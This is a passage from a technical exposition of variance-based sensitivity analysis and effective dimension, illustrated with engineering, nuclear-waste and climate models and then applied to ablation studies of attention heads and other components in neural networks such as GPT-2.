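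A product can have a much higher mean dimension. Suppose the output is g₁(x₁) × g₂(x₂) × … × g_d(x_d), where factor j has mean μ_j and variance σ_j². Writing each factor as its mean plus a deviation and multiplying out gives one term for every set of inputs. The term for a set u is the product of the deviations of the factors in u and the means of the others, so its variance is the product of σ_j² over the inputs in u and μ_j² over the rest.

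Now let r_j = σ_j² / (μ_j² + σ_j²), the part of the factor's mean square that comes from its variance. The share of each term is the same as the probability of drawing its set by including each input j independently with probability r_j and discarding any empty draw. The expected size of the set is

mean dimension = Σ r_j / (1 − Π (1 − r_j))

where Π means the product over all the inputs. The numerator is the expected size before discarding empty draws, and the denominator is the probability that a draw is not empty. Hoyt and Owen give the same formula in terms of μ_j and σ_j.

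For ten factors with the same mean and standard deviation, the results are as follows.

| Standard deviation ÷ mean | r | Share of one-input terms | Superposition dimension | Mean dimension |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.01 | 96% | 2 | 1.05 |
| 0.5 | 0.2 | 30% | 5 | 2.24 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 1% | 9 | 5.00 |
| mean is zero | 1 | 0% | 10 | 10 |

When each factor varies little around a large mean, changing one factor has nearly the same effect whatever the others are. When the means are zero, the effect of one factor depends entirely on the others, and only the ten-way interaction remains. With 100 factors instead of ten, the mean dimension in the first row rises from 1.05 to 1.57. If all the factors are positive, taking the logarithm of the output turns the product into a sum and reduces the mean dimension to 1.

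Other functions of many inputs have a low mean dimension without being additive. Liu and Owen found that the minimum of d independent inputs, each uniform between 0 and 1, has a mean dimension of 2(d + 1)/(d + 3). This is 1.69 for ten inputs and stays below 2 no matter how many inputs there are.

Jumps in a function can raise its mean dimension. In *Mean Dimension of Ridge Functions*, Hoyt and Owen studied functions that depend on normally distributed inputs only through one weighted sum. The mean dimension stays bounded as the number of inputs, d, grows if the function has no jumps and its slope is bounded. If the function jumps at some value of the sum, the mean dimension can grow in proportion to √d, unless a few inputs dominate the sum.

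### High-order terms behind a low average

A mean dimension near 1 limits how much variance high-order terms can hold. Suppose it is 1 + ε. Subtracting one from the order of every term gives

Σ (|u| − 1) S_u = ε

Every term of order k or higher contributes at least k − 1 times its share of the variance to this sum, so together these terms account for at most ε/(k − 1) of the variance. Owen states this bound for the terms of order k.

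With a mean dimension of 1.1, interactions can account for at most 10% of the variance, which happens when they are all pairs. Terms of order ten or higher can account for at most 1.1%, and terms of order 100 or higher for at most 0.1%. A function with 10% of its variance in pairs and one with 1.1% in a single ten-way term both have a mean dimension of 1.1 if the rest of their variance is in main effects. The average squared order is 1.3 for the first function and 2.1 for the second, so it distinguishes them. Owen describes ways to estimate the average squared order with computation that grows only in proportion to the number of inputs.

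The bound is most useful when ε is very small. Owen made 50 estimates of the mean dimension of 1/(1 + Σ x_j/j!), a function of 500 inputs. The average estimate was 1.0052, with an interval from 1.0036 to 1.0068. If the true value lies in that interval, interactions together account for less than 0.7% of the variance, so the superposition dimension is 1.

An interaction with a small share of the variance can have a large effect at particular settings. Suppose ten independent switches are each on half the time. Each switch that is on adds 2 to the output, and having all ten on adds another 10. The output is then 30, although the separate effects add up to only 20. But all ten are on in only one of the 1,024 settings, so main effects account for 99.1% of the variance. The superposition dimension is 1 and the mean dimension is 1.04. For a neural network, the setting with every component on is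 the intact network, which is usually the one researchers want to explain.

### Adding detail to a model

Modellers often add detail hoping to make predictions more accurate. In *Models with higher effective dimensions tend to produce more uncertain estimates*, Puy, Beneventano and colleagues (2022) tested how this affects the spread of the output, measured by the coefficient of variation (the standard deviation divided by the mean). They used the superposition dimension with the 99% threshold, but calculated terms only up to order three and recorded any higher dimension as "4 or more". They replaced the usual truncation dimension with the number of inputs whose total effect was above 0.05.

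Their first example was PSACOIN Level 0, a model of radioactive material leaking from a waste repository. It has ten uncertain inputs and follows the material through four stages.

| Last stage in the model | Inputs with T_i above 0.05 | Superposition dimension |
|---|---|---|
| Waste | 1 | 1 |
| Buffer around the waste | 2 | 2 |
| Surrounding rock | 5 | 4 or more |
| Water and food chain | 6 | 4 or more |

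The coefficient of variation rose at every stage, and rose most between the buffer and the rock. Puy and colleagues therefore suggest that regulators limit the radioactivity leaving the buffer instead of the final dose to people, because the model predicts that radioactivity more precisely.

In their second example, Puy and colleagues estimated how much water farmers need to irrigate wheat. One step is to calculate evaporation from a reference crop. About 50 equations exist for this, and the results of two popular ones can differ by a factor of two or more. When Puy and colleagues added an input that chose between those two at random, the superposition dimension rose only from 2 to 3 and the number of influential inputs from 5 to 6, but the output became much more uncertain. A modeller who picks one equation gets a narrower range of results only by ignoring the possibility that the other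 is right.

The pattern was less consistent in three epidemic models. The simplest had a superposition dimension of 2 for all five population groups that the models shared, such as people with full immunity. Adding vaccination raised it to 3 but hardly changed the spread of the output. A version with several vaccination strategies reached 4 or more for four of the five groups and generally gave the most uncertain results, especially late in the simulation.

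Puy and colleagues also generated more than two million artificial functions from 13 basic shapes. Uncertainty tended to rise with the number of inputs and the highest order of interaction, but adding inputs without allowing higher-order interactions did not necessarily increase it. With 15 inputs, allowing higher-order interactions was enough to increase uncertainty. Part of this increase probably comes from how they built the functions. Allowing pairs among 15 inputs adds 105 terms to the original 15, and allowing groups of three adds another 455, without reducing the weight of each term.

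A higher effective dimension does not always mean a more uncertain output. For example, adding an independent random amount to the output raises its variance but reduces the share due to interactions. Effective dimension and uncertainty do rise together when a model multiplies uncertain quantities. If each factor's standard deviation is half its mean, going from one factor to two raises the coefficient of variation from 0.5 to 0.75 and the mean dimension from 1 to 1.11. With ten factors, the coefficient of variation is 2.88 and the mean dimension is 2.24. Models that pass material or people from one stage to the next often multiply in this way, which may explain much of the pattern in the nuclear-waste and epidemic examples.

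## How often low-order terms dominate in engineering and climate models

An analyst who estimates only main effects and pairs assumes that the other terms are small. Statisticians who design experiments rely on three rules of thumb. Effect sparsity means only a few effects matter. Effect hierarchy means main effects tend to be larger than pair interactions, and pair interactions larger than higher-order interactions. Effect heredity means an interaction rarely matters unless at least one of its inputs has an important main effect. The evidence for these rules comes mainly from engineering experiments and climate models.

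### Active effects in 113 data sets

In a factorial experiment, an engineer gives each input a few settings, usually two, and tests many combinations of them. Li (2006), in *System Regularities in Design of Experiments and Their Application*, analysed 113 data sets from published factorial experiments, including one on a wet clutch. Li, Sudarsanam and Frey also covered this survey in an article that year.

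Li used a procedure called Lenth's method to decide which effects were active, meaning too large to put down to noise. About 41% of the possible main effects were active, compared with about 11% of the pair interactions and a smaller share of the interactions among three inputs. The pairs also followed the heredity rule:

| Inputs in the pair with an active main effect | Chance that their interaction is active |
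|---|---|
| Both | 33% |
| One | 4.5% |
| Neither | 0.5% |

The rates in the table are percentages of possible effects, and there are many more pairs than inputs. If four of ten inputs are active, these rates imply about three active pairs. An analyst who looked for interactions only between two active inputs would test 6 of the 45 pairs and miss more than a third of the active ones. Also testing the pairs with one active input would reveal nearly all of them, but would bring the total to 30 pairs.

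Lenth's method tends to mark few effects as active because it assumes that most effects are zero and estimates the noise from the median size of all the effects. A two-level experiment with four inputs has 15 effects, 11 of them interactions, so the median effect is usually an interaction. Suppose all 11 interactions are real and equally large, and each main effect is four times as large. The method then treats the interactions as noise and marks only the main effects as active, although the interactions account for 15% of the variance. The 11% is therefore the share of pair interactions that stood out from the other effects, and weaker ones may also have been real.

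Most of the active pair interactions were synergistic. When engineers used the main effects to raise the output, the interactions raised it further, but when they used them to lower it, the interactions generally counteracted the reduction. Multiplication produces this pattern. If two changes each raise an output of 100 by half, adding the separate gains predicts 200, but the product is 225. If each change halves the output, adding the losses predicts 0, but the product is 25.

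### An argument from physical models

Rabitz and Aliş (1999), in *General foundations of high-dimensional model representations*, argue that in most well-defined physical systems, only relatively low-order joint effects of the inputs contribute much to the output. They call these effects "correlations", but don't mean statistical correlations between the inputs' values. Their high-dimensional model representations expand the output into one-input terms, two-input terms and so on. The functional ANOVA is one such expansion.

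If low-order terms dominate, analysts can study many inputs with a manageable number of model runs. A function of 100 inputs has about 10³⁰ possible terms, but only 5,050 of them involve one or two inputs. *High dimensional model representations* (2001) cites broad evidence that the number of runs needed often grows much more slowly than exponentially with the number of inputs. *High-dimensional model representations generated from low order terms* describes terms above order two as often negligible. These are generalisations from experience, and exceptions are easy to construct. For example, the variance of a product of ten inputs with mean zero comes entirely from one ten-way term.

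Calculus partly explains why low-order terms dominate. Suppose the function is smooth and each input varies by up to h on either side of a central value. For small h, the one-input terms grow in proportion to h, the two-input terms to h² and the three-input terms to h³, so their variances grow as h², h⁴ and h⁶. Halving every range therefore cuts the variance of the two-input terms, relative to that of the one-input terms, to a quarter, and the relative variance of the three-input terms to a sixteenth. Over a narrow enough range, any smooth function is nearly additive, unless its slopes at the centre are all zero.

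The position of the range matters as well as its width. For the product x₁x₂, with both inputs uniform, the interaction accounts for these shares of the variance:

| Range of both inputs | Share of the interaction |
|---|---|
| −1 to 1 | 100% |
| 0 to 1 | 14% |
| 1 to 2 | 2% |

Many physical inputs, such as lengths, concentrations and reaction rates, are positive and vary around a value well above zero. A model that multiplies such inputs can still be almost additive over the sampled ranges. The inputs' distance from zero also helps explain heredity, because multiplying two such inputs gives both of them main effects. Both patterns can disappear when the ranges change. In the nuclear risk formula that Borgonovo studied, widening the input distributions raised the share of interactions from 6% to 43%.

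### Aerosols and bright clouds

Some of the most detailed climate evidence comes from studies of aerosols, the small airborne particles on which cloud droplets form. More particles generally mean more droplets and brighter clouds, which reflect more sunlight and cool the planet. In *The magnitude and causes of uncertainty in global model simulations*, Lee, Pringle and colleagues (2013) used a global model called GLOMAP to study the concentration of particles large enough to form droplets. Experts listed 37 uncertain parameters, and the team dropped nine after a preliminary study. They ran the model at 168 settings of the remaining 28, fitted an emulator for every grid cell and month, and checked the emulators against 84 more runs.

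The experts chose each range so that the true value was very unlikely to lie outside it, which made the ranges wider than in most sensitivity studies. The resulting standard deviation of the output was about 30% of the mean over some oceans and 40–100% over most land. Narrow ranges are therefore not an obvious explanation for any additivity this ensemble shows.

Carslaw, Lee and colleagues (2013), in *Large contribution of natural aerosols to uncertainty in indirect forcing*, used the same model and number of parameters to study how much aerosols have brightened clouds since 1750. They ran the model twice at each of 168 parameter settings, once with the human emissions of 1750 and once with those of 2000. The output was the forcing, the resulting change in the planet's radiation balance, which averaged −1.16 watts per square metre with a standard deviation of 0.22.

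Eight parameters accounted for 92% of the variance in the global forcing. Natural emissions, such as sulphur from volcanoes and marine life, contributed 45% of the variance, human emissions 34%, and the processes that shape the particles 19%. That leaves about 2% for interactions in the annual average. Carslaw and colleagues estimated that interactions generally contributed less than 10%, and concluded that their ranking of the parameters did not depend strongly on how the rest of the model was set up.

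The simulations took winds and temperatures from weather records, which removed one possible source of interactions, because changes in the aerosols could not alter the weather and thereby change how other parameters acted. Lee and colleagues did this partly because freely evolving weather would have added variation that they could not attribute to the parameters.

The choice of output also affected what counted as an interaction. Apart from fires, natural emissions were the same in both runs of a pair, so they caused no forcing by themselves. They mattered because human pollution brightens clouds more when the air is clean to begin with. This is an interaction between natural emissions and pollution in the ordinary sense, but it appears as a main effect because the output was the change in radiation from 1750 to 2000. If the output had been the radiation in a single run, with the year as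 another input, the same effect would have appeared as an interaction with the year. Whenever the output is a difference between two runs, interactions with whatever changed between them become main effects.

### Nine pollutants and surface temperature

In a more recent climate study, *Using a Gaussian Process Emulator to approximate the climate response patterns*, Mansfield, Nowack and colleagues (2025) found almost no interactions among nine inputs of the climate model HadGEM3. The inputs were the concentrations of carbon dioxide and methane, sulphur emissions from six regions, and particles from burning vegetation in the tropics. The researchers trained emulators on 80 runs to predict the surface temperature averaged over the first five years after a change in these inputs.

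Carbon dioxide accounted for about 90% of the variance in every region. The main effects of all nine inputs together accounted for almost all of the variance, leaving less than 0.01% for interactions. The wide range for carbon dioxide, from 282 to 834 parts per million, does not explain why this share is so small, because interactions among the other pollutants made up less than about 0.1% of the roughly 10% of variance that carbon dioxide did not cause.

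The emulator is a more likely weak point. Mansfield and colleagues tested it on 18 further runs, and most of its regional predictions were accurate. The clear exception was a run with all inputs well above present levels. In that run, HadGEM3 warmed by around 1 °C in most regions, but the emulator predicted much less warming because it overestimated the cooling from aerosols. Mansfield and colleagues expect this cooling to level off at high emissions, as clouds become less sensitive to additional particles.

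An emulator that missed interactions would fail in this way, predicting well for most settings but with a large error where many inputs are high together. An emulator that missed the levelling-off for each pollutant separately would fail in the same way, so we cannot tell from one run which it missed. But the 0.01% describes the emulator, and 80 runs of a model with random weather cannot show that interactions in HadGEM3 itself are that small.

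### A nuclear-waste model with strong interactions

Level E is a simulator of radioactive material escaping from an underground waste site. It has 12 uncertain inputs and predicts the highest radiation dose that people would receive. It runs fast enough for Hahn and colleagues to train a neural network on 50,000 runs and test it on another 20,000, where it explained 97% of the variance. They used this network as an emulator to estimate the total-effect indices:

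| Input | T_i |
|---|---|
| Stream flow rate | 0.66 |
| Water velocity in the first rock layer | 0.63 |
| Retention of neptunium in the first layer | 0.21 |
| Water velocity in the second layer | 0.13 |
| Retention of neptunium in the second layer | 0.13 |
| Length of the first layer | 0.12 |
| Length of the second layer | 0.07 |
| The other five inputs together | about 0.06 |

Hahn and colleagues report a mean dimension of about 2.10, although the indices in their table add up to 2.01. Both figures are about twice the value for an additive function, which is 1. Main effects and pairwise interactions alone cannot produce a mean dimension above 2, so the estimates also suggest some terms of order three or higher.

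The two largest indices show a strong interaction. Terms that involve the stream flow rate account for 66% of the variance, and terms that involve the first water velocity account for 63%. These shares add up to 129%, so terms that involve both inputs must account for at least 29%. This is plausibly because a stream with a high flow dilutes whatever reaches it, so the effect of any change underground depends on the flow. If the dose is proportional to the release divided by the flow, taking the logarithm of the dose removes the interaction between release and flow.

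Level E also outputs a maximum over time, whereas the aerosol studies use an average. As in Level E, high-order interactions matter in the waste model PSACOIN Level 0, and in the coarse version of E3SM, one cloud parameter affected sea surface temperature mainly through interactions.

### Outputs that record a failure

Engineers often want to know whether a quantity exceeds a limit, such as the temperature at which a fuel rod fails. Recording only "yes" or "no" can create high-order interactions in a system that had none. Suppose the underlying quantity is a sum of a very large number of independent, normally distributed inputs, all with the same weight. The sum itself is additive. The following shares apply to an output that is 1 when the sum exceeds a limit and 0 otherwise:

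| Chance of exceeding the limit | Main effects | Main effects and pairs |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 64% | 64% |
| 1% | 7% | 27% |
| 0.1% | 1% | 7% |

For a limit that the system exceeds once in a thousand runs, main effects and pairwise interactions together leave 93% of the variance unexplained. A single input can hardly cause such a rare failure, because many others must be unfavourable at the same time. The main effects still show which inputs make failure more likely, but an emulator with only single and pair terms would predict failures poorly.

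In such a case, the analyst can emulate the underlying quantity and apply the limit afterwards, but only if the simulator reports that quantity and it varies smoothly. A simulator that crashes or switches abruptly between regimes may not have a smooth output to emulate.

### When the base state changes the ranking

Low interaction shares can also make a parameter ranking seem permanent when it is not. Wynn, Watson-Parris and colleagues (2026), in *Base-state dependence of parameter sensitivity for the Twomey effect*, studied how pollution brightens liquid clouds in the climate model CAM6. They used 162 simulations that varied 19 parameters, and measured sensitivity with the PAWN index, which compares whole output distributions.

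When every parameter was sampled uniformly over its full range, the most influential one was an exponent in the formula for how quickly cloud water turns to rain. Wynn and colleagues then used emulators to search more than a billion parameter settings and kept those that matched the default model's present-day clouds and reflected sunlight. Within those settings, the exponent's influence fell by 77%, and sea-salt emissions and the parameters that control how particles become droplets ranked highest. Wynn and colleagues call the exponent's original rank a false positive, because the exponent mostly controls how much cloud water there is to brighten.

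A reversal like this can occur without an interaction. In the additive function 3x₁ + x₂, with both inputs between −1 and 1, x₁ accounts for 90% of the variance. If an analyst keeps only the settings where x₁ lies between −0.1 and 0.1, its share falls to 8%. The matching in CAM6 may have had a similar effect by ruling out extreme values of the exponent.

There is also a physical reason to expect an interaction. Wynn and colleagues point out that more particles cannot brighten the clouds if there are no clouds. The PAWN index does not separate this effect from the effect of the narrower range. An analyst could separate them by computing the interaction between the exponent and the droplet parameters before and after the matching, although the second calculation would have to account for inputs that are no longer independent.

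In the same study, the leading parameters for the other two cloud responses, changes in cloud water and in cloud cover, stayed the same after the matching. The parameter ranking can therefore be stable for one output and unstable for another in the same set of runs.

### Averages and logarithms

Most of the climate results above describe averages over a month, several years or the whole planet. Averaging can cancel interactions. Suppose the output in one region is x₁ + x₂ + x₁x₂ and in another x₁ + x₂ − x₁x₂, where each input is −1 or 1. The interaction accounts for a third of the variance in each region, but the average of the two regions is x₁ + x₂, which has no interaction. Main effects can cancel in the same way, so averaging lowers the interactions' share of the variance only when the main effects agree across places and times more than the interactions do.

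Local results can differ considerably from the global result. In CAM6, after the matching, the parameter that most influenced cloud brightening varied by region. It was the speed of small updraughts over polluted land, the number of activated droplets near coasts, and sea salt in the central North Pacific. An analyst interested in one region would need the indices for that region.

How much low-order terms dominate also depends on the scale of the output. Analysts who study the logarithm of a concentration or dose will find fewer interactions caused by multiplication than those who study the quantity itself. The logarithmic result is correct, but it describes proportional rather than absolute changes.

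Sampling inputs on a logarithmic scale can make interactions look more important. Lee and colleagues spaced the training values of their emission factors evenly on such a scale, including factors for biofuel and biomass burning that ran from 0.25 to 4. Suppose the output is the product of two such factors. If both are uniform between 0.25 and 4, their interaction accounts for 11% of the variance. If their logarithms are uniform instead, it accounts for 22%, because each factor then varies more relative to its mean.

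### Emulators and selection

The aerosol and temperature studies computed their indices from emulators, so the indices reflect only the interactions that the emulators learnt. The 28 aerosol parameters form 378 pairs, more than twice the number of parameter settings used to train the emulator. Lee and colleagues assumed that the output varied smoothly. They state that their emulator would not handle sudden jumps, which they thought unlikely in a monthly average. They also computed the variance from the emulator's average prediction, which can hide weak interactions.

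Some methods exclude interactions. Ghosh and Regayre, for example, used an additive model to divide the variance of their UKESM1 output among 37 parameters. Results from these methods can rank parameters, but they are not evidence that interactions are small.

Among four of the models discussed so far, the share of interactions rises with the number of runs:

| Model and output | Inputs | Runs behind the estimate | Share of interactions |
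|---|---|---|---|
| HadGEM3, surface temperature | 9 | 80 | below 0.01% |
| GLOMAP, cloud forcing | 28 | 168 pairs | generally below 10% |
| Level E, highest dose | 12 | 50,000 | at least 29% |
| Population growth | 3 | 114,688 | 74% |

Four models are too few to establish a trend, and they differ in other ways. For example, the two slow models have averaged outputs, while the two fast ones contain strong multiplication. Too few runs could also produce the same pattern. Hahn and colleagues found that a neural network needed about 200 runs of the Ishigami function, which has only three inputs, before its estimated mean dimension came close to the true value of 1.24. Fitting an emulator to 80 or 168 runs of Level E would test this directly by showing how much of the known interaction it recovers.

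Choosing which inputs to include can also hide interactions. Mansfield and colleagues left out pollutants whose effects were too small to distinguish from natural variation in regional climate. This was reasonable with 80 runs, but it favours inputs with strong effects of their own. It is most likely to exclude inputs that act mainly through interactions, and indices calculated later cannot reveal the omission.

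Publication may add to the bias, because Li's survey includes only published experiments, and an experiment with a few clear main effects is easier to explain than one with many interactions. Standard test cases may be biased in the opposite direction. Researchers choose them partly because they are difficult, so models such as Level E and the Ishigami function may have stronger interactions than a typical simulator.

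## Component ablation as a sensitivity experiment

The range of each input to a simulator partly determines how much low-order terms dominate. In an ablation experiment, each input has only two settings, kept or ablated, so the retention probability p replaces the range. A researcher draws a mask by keeping each component with probability p, independently of the others. This makes the inputs independent, so the functional ANOVA and the Sobol indices apply directly.

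### Main and total effects of a switch

Let D_i be the drop in the output when component i is ablated and the others stay as they are. D_i can differ for every setting of the other components, which make up component i's background.

The main effect depends on the average output at each setting of component i. There are two such averages, and they differ by the mean of D_i over all backgrounds. A quantity that takes one value with probability p and another with probability 1 − p has a variance of p(1 − p) times the squared difference between the values. The unnormalised main effect is therefore

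V_i = p(1 − p) × (mean of D_i)²

For the total effect, the researcher fixes the background first. The output can then take two values, which differ by D_i, so its variance is p(1 − p)D_i². Averaging over backgrounds gives

V_Ti = p(1 − p) × mean of (D_i²)

The mean of the squares minus the square of the mean is the variance, so the gap between the two effects is

V_Ti − V_i = p(1 − p) × variance of D_i across backgrounds

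A component therefore has interactions exactly when the effect of removing it varies with the state of the other components. Dividing V_i and V_Ti by the output variance gives S_i and T_i. With p = 0.5, these are the formulas for two-setting inputs in Morris screening.

For a pair of components i and j, let D_ij be the output with both components kept, minus the output with only i, minus the output with only j, plus the output with neither. The variance of the pair term is p²(1 − p)² times the square of the mean of D_ij. The mean also has a sign, which the pair index loses because it uses the square.

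The same quantities appear in the study of functions of coin flips. *A composition theorem for the Fourier Entropy-Influence conjecture* (2013) defines the "influence" of a variable as the average variance it causes when all the other variables are fixed at random values. This is the same as V_Ti. Chang (2025), in *A Lower Bound for the Fourier Entropy of Boolean Functions*, gives the total-effect formula for biased coins.

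The formulas assume that each switch controls one component and that the output can respond. *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* (2026) describes how either assumption can fail in GPT-2 small. A natural way to ablate a head in code is to zero part of the attention layer's output, but the layer has already mixed its heads together by that point, so the measured effect belongs to no single head. The paper also reports a test on an arithmetic task where the model scored 0% before any ablation. Ablation cannot lower a score of zero, so this test cannot identify heads that help.

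### Two redundant heads

Suppose a behaviour needs at least one of two heads, so the output is 1 if either is kept and 0 if both are ablated. Ablating either head alone leaves the output at 1.

With random masks, D₁ is 0 when the second head is kept, which has probability p, and 1 when it is ablated. The mean of D₁ is therefore 1 − p, and so is the mean of D₁². That gives

- a main effect of p(1 − p)³ for each head
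- a total effect of p(1 − p)² for each head
- a difference of p²(1 − p)², which is the variance of the pair term.

The output is 0 with probability (1 − p)², so its variance is (1 − p)²(1 − (1 − p)²), or p(1 − p)²(2 − p). Dividing the pair's interaction variance by this total gives a share of p/(2 − p).

| p | S_i of each head | Share of the pair | T_i of each head | Output variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
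| 0.1 | 0.47 | 0.05 | 0.53 | 0.154 |
| 0.5 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.67 | 0.188 |
| 0.9 | 0.09 | 0.82 | 0.91 | 0.0099 |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.0001 |

Every row describes the same network, but a researcher who keeps 10% of the components would call it nearly additive, while one who keeps 90% would call it almost pure interaction.

If the behaviour needs both heads together, the pattern reverses. The pair's share of the variance is then (1 − p)/(1 + p), which is 0.82 at p = 0.1 and 0.05 at p = 0.9. The difference between the two cases grows with more components. With ten heads and p = 0.9, the mean dimension is 1.5 if the behaviour needs all of them and 9.0 if any one is enough. At p = 0.5, both are 5.0.

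The name-copying heads of GPT-2 small are a real case of redundancy. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reports that ablating the three main heads lowers the logit difference of 2.57 by only 0.28, because eight backup heads compensate. Ablating the backups as well does 1.9 times as much damage as expected from the separate effects.

### What "low order dominates" refers to

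A large share can be a share of very little variance, as the last column of the table shows. At p = 0.9, both heads are off in only one mask in a hundred, so the pair's interaction accounts for 82% of a very small variance. Suppose the network also has a third head that adds 1 to the output regardless of whether the other two are on. The interaction's share of the variance is then 14% at p = 0.5, 8% at p = 0.9 and 1% at p = 0.99.

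As p approaches 1, the variance of a term with k components shrinks in proportion to (1 − p)^k. Single effects therefore account for most of the variance close to the intact network, as they do in a smooth simulator whose inputs vary over narrow ranges. In both settings, the exception is when changing any one component or input has no effect by itself. All the variance then comes from interactions, as it does with the redundant heads alone.

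Whether low-order terms dominate therefore depends on both the network and the distribution of masks. The notation can hide this dependence. *Sharp threshold phenomena in statistical physics* (2018) points out that the influence of an on-off variable depends on p, even though the symbol for influence doesn't include p.

In *Decomposing and Editing Predictions by Modeling Model Computation*, Shah, Ilyas and Mądry (2024) tested how well additive models predict the effects of random ablation. They divided GPT-2 into 64,512 components, each a vector of weights, and fitted an additive model with one coefficient per component to the results of 200,000 random masks, each ablating 2.5% of the components. On new masks, the average correlation between predicted and actual outputs was 0.89 when 1% of the components were ablated, 0.85 at 2.5% and 0.83 at 5%. The model was most accurate when the fewest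 components were ablated, even though it was fitted to masks that ablated more.

In a network with many components, a mask can be far from the intact network even when the retention probability is near 1, because it still ablates many components. Each mask in the GPT-2 experiment ablated 2.5% of the components, or about 1,600. In an image classifier with 22,720 components, Shah and colleagues ablated 5%, or 1,136 at a time. The sum of single-ablation effects had a correlation of 0.34 with the true outputs, compared with 0.65 for the model fitted to random masks. They also fitted a version to masks that ablated 10% of the components, and each version predicted best on masks similar to those it was trained on.

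Some common tests of circuits, the small sets of components that supposedly carry out a task, also use masks far from the intact network. Miller and colleagues distinguish tests that ablate the circuit from tests that ablate everything outside it. For a circuit of 20 heads in GPT-2 small, ablating the circuit keeps 86% of the heads, while ablating everything outside it keeps 14%. If heads outside the circuit can do the same work as those inside it, the two tests can lead to different conclusions about whether the circuit matters.

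Random masks can also miss rare but important combinations. If any one of ten heads can support a behaviour, masks that keep each head with probability p = 0.9 switch off all ten only once in ten billion draws. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) therefore uses two kinds of mask to check whether supposedly unimportant pieces of a network's weights can be removed. Some masks are random, and others come from a gradient-based search for the combination that changes the output most. The second kind tests the worst case, which an average over masks cannot reveal.

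Varying p also gives a check for interactions that takes little compute. The researcher averages the output over random masks at several values of p and plots the averages against p. By the Margulis–Russo formula, the slope of this curve is the sum of the mean effects D_i of all the components. *Sharp threshold phenomena in statistical physics* proves the formula for yes-or-no outputs that only rise as components are added, but the same argument works for any output if each D_i is a signed effect, not an absolute value. In an additive network the mean effects do not depend on p, so the curve is a straight line.

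A bend in the curve therefore shows interactions. The curve's second derivative is twice the sum of the mean D_ij over all pairs. For the redundant heads, the average output is 1 − (1 − p)², with a second derivative of −2, because D₁₂ is −1. A straight line does not rule out interactions, since positive and negative ones can cancel.

### Expanding around the intact network

Researchers often ablate heads one at a time and then in pairs, always starting from the intact network. This estimates a different decomposition, called the anchored or cut decomposition. Mase, Owen and Seiler (2019), in *Explaining black box decisions by Shapley cohort refinement*, trace it back at least to Sobol′ in 1969. Wherever the ANOVA averages over the other inputs, the anchored decomposition sets them to fixed reference values, the anchor. With the intact network as the anchor:

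1. The constant is the output of the intact network.
2. The term for one component is the change in the output when the researcher ablates that component alone.
3. The term for a pair is the change from ablating both, minus the two single changes.
4. The term for a larger set is the change from ablating the whole set, minus the terms of all its smaller subsets.

The terms add up to the exact output for every mask, as in the ANOVA. Mase and colleagues point out that the inputs need not be independent, or even random. But the terms are generally not orthogonal, so their variances do not add up to the variance of the output and cannot be reported as shares of it.

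The choice of anchor can change every term below the highest order. For the two redundant heads:

| Anchor | Constant | First head | Second head | Pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intact, with terms for ablating heads | 1 | 0 | 0 | −1 |
| Both ablated, with terms for restoring heads | 0 | +1 | +1 | −1 |

Both rows describe the same function, but the single effects in the first row suggest that neither head matters, while those in the second suggest that each is sufficient. The ANOVA with p = 0.5 gives each head a mean effect of 0.5, halfway between its single effects in the two rows. As p approaches 1, the ANOVA terms approach those in the first row. More generally, *ANOVA Gaussian process modeling for high-dimensional stochastic computational models* (2019) describes the anchored decomposition as an ANOVA whose input distribution puts all its weight on the anchor.

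For simulators, the choice of anchor matters mostly because it affects accuracy. *Clustering based Multiple Anchors High-Dimensional Model Representation* (2023) explains that the approximation error depends mainly on the anchor and that using several anchors often reduces it. *ANOVA Gaussian process modeling for high-dimensional stochastic computational models* cites earlier advice to choose a point where the output is close to its mean. The intact network is rarely such a point, because it usually performs better than its ablated versions and so its output lies near the top of the range.

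The intact network can still be the right anchor, depending on the research question. Owen recommends the anchored decomposition for functions in which only a few inputs at a time can differ from their default values. Anchoring at the intact network therefore suits a study of what happens when two or three heads fail, but not one that tries to predict the output with half the heads off.

Gong and colleagues prove that information about single components of the intact network is not always enough to find backups. A completely dormant backup can have the same activation and gradient as an irrelevant head, and the same single-ablation effect of zero. Their remedy amounts to using a second anchor. They measure the effect of ablating each candidate head in the intact network, measure it again after removing a known set of heads, and rank the candidates by how much the size of the effect grows.

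The change in a candidate's effect between the two anchors is the sum of its interactions of every order with the removed heads. With three heads removed, each candidate has seven such interaction terms. Testing the other 141 heads takes two masks per head plus two shared masks, or 284 in total.

Gong and colleagues tried this on the eight documented backups. A randomly chosen backup ranked above a randomly chosen other head 94% of the time, compared with 60% when they ranked heads by single ablation. When they used other sets of three heads whose removal did similar damage, the figure fell to about 40%, worse than chance. The method therefore depends on knowing which heads to remove first.

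### Variance over masks and variance over prompts

So far the prompt has been fixed, but researchers usually average over many prompts, and the result depends on whether they average before or after computing effects. Suppose a head raises the logit difference by 2 on half of the prompts and lowers it by 2 on the other half. If the researcher averages the output over prompts first, D_i is zero for every mask and the head seems irrelevant. If the researcher computes the total effect for each prompt and then averages, the result is 4p(1 − p). The first calculation measures the head's influence on average performance, and the second measures its influence on individual answers.

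The variance can also come from prompts instead of masks. In *Beyond Importance*, Guo, Du and Chen (2026) replace only one layer's output with its output on a similar prompt. They take half the mean squared change in the logit difference, as in Jansen's formula, and divide it by the variance of the intact network's logit difference across prompts. A layer that adds the same amount on every prompt scores zero because the swap does not change its output, though it would have a main effect over random masks.

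Guo and colleagues also compute a version with zero ablation. It measures damage on the same scale but is not a share of variance, because zero ablation doesn't draw the new value from the same distribution as the old one. The factor of one half in Jansen's formula is correct only when both values come from the same distribution.

The two versions can rank layers differently. In a test of factual recall in GPT-2 small, the first MLP layer ranked first among the 24 attention and MLP layers in Guo and colleagues' analysis, but ninth by zero ablation. Its swap index was 2.3 times its zero-ablation index, so wrong information from this layer does more harm than no information. For the prompt "Yahoo! Tech is owned by", swapping in the layer's activation from a prompt about the Cologne Carnival moved the correct answer from first place to 95th.

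A true Sobol index cannot exceed 1, so Guo and colleagues treat any higher estimate as a warning that the swap has produced an unrealistic state. Such states can occur because the switches in a random mask are set independently, while activations in different layers vary together across prompts.

### Terms that a small design cannot separate

A mask that ablates several components measures only their combined effect. In *Mechanistic Tomography*, Erramilli (2026) compares this to an equation with several unknowns. A mask that changes heads 2 and 5 gives a weighted sum of their effects, and the researcher needs other masks to separate them. If the masks are too few or badly chosen, some effects can't be separated, a problem statisticians call aliasing.

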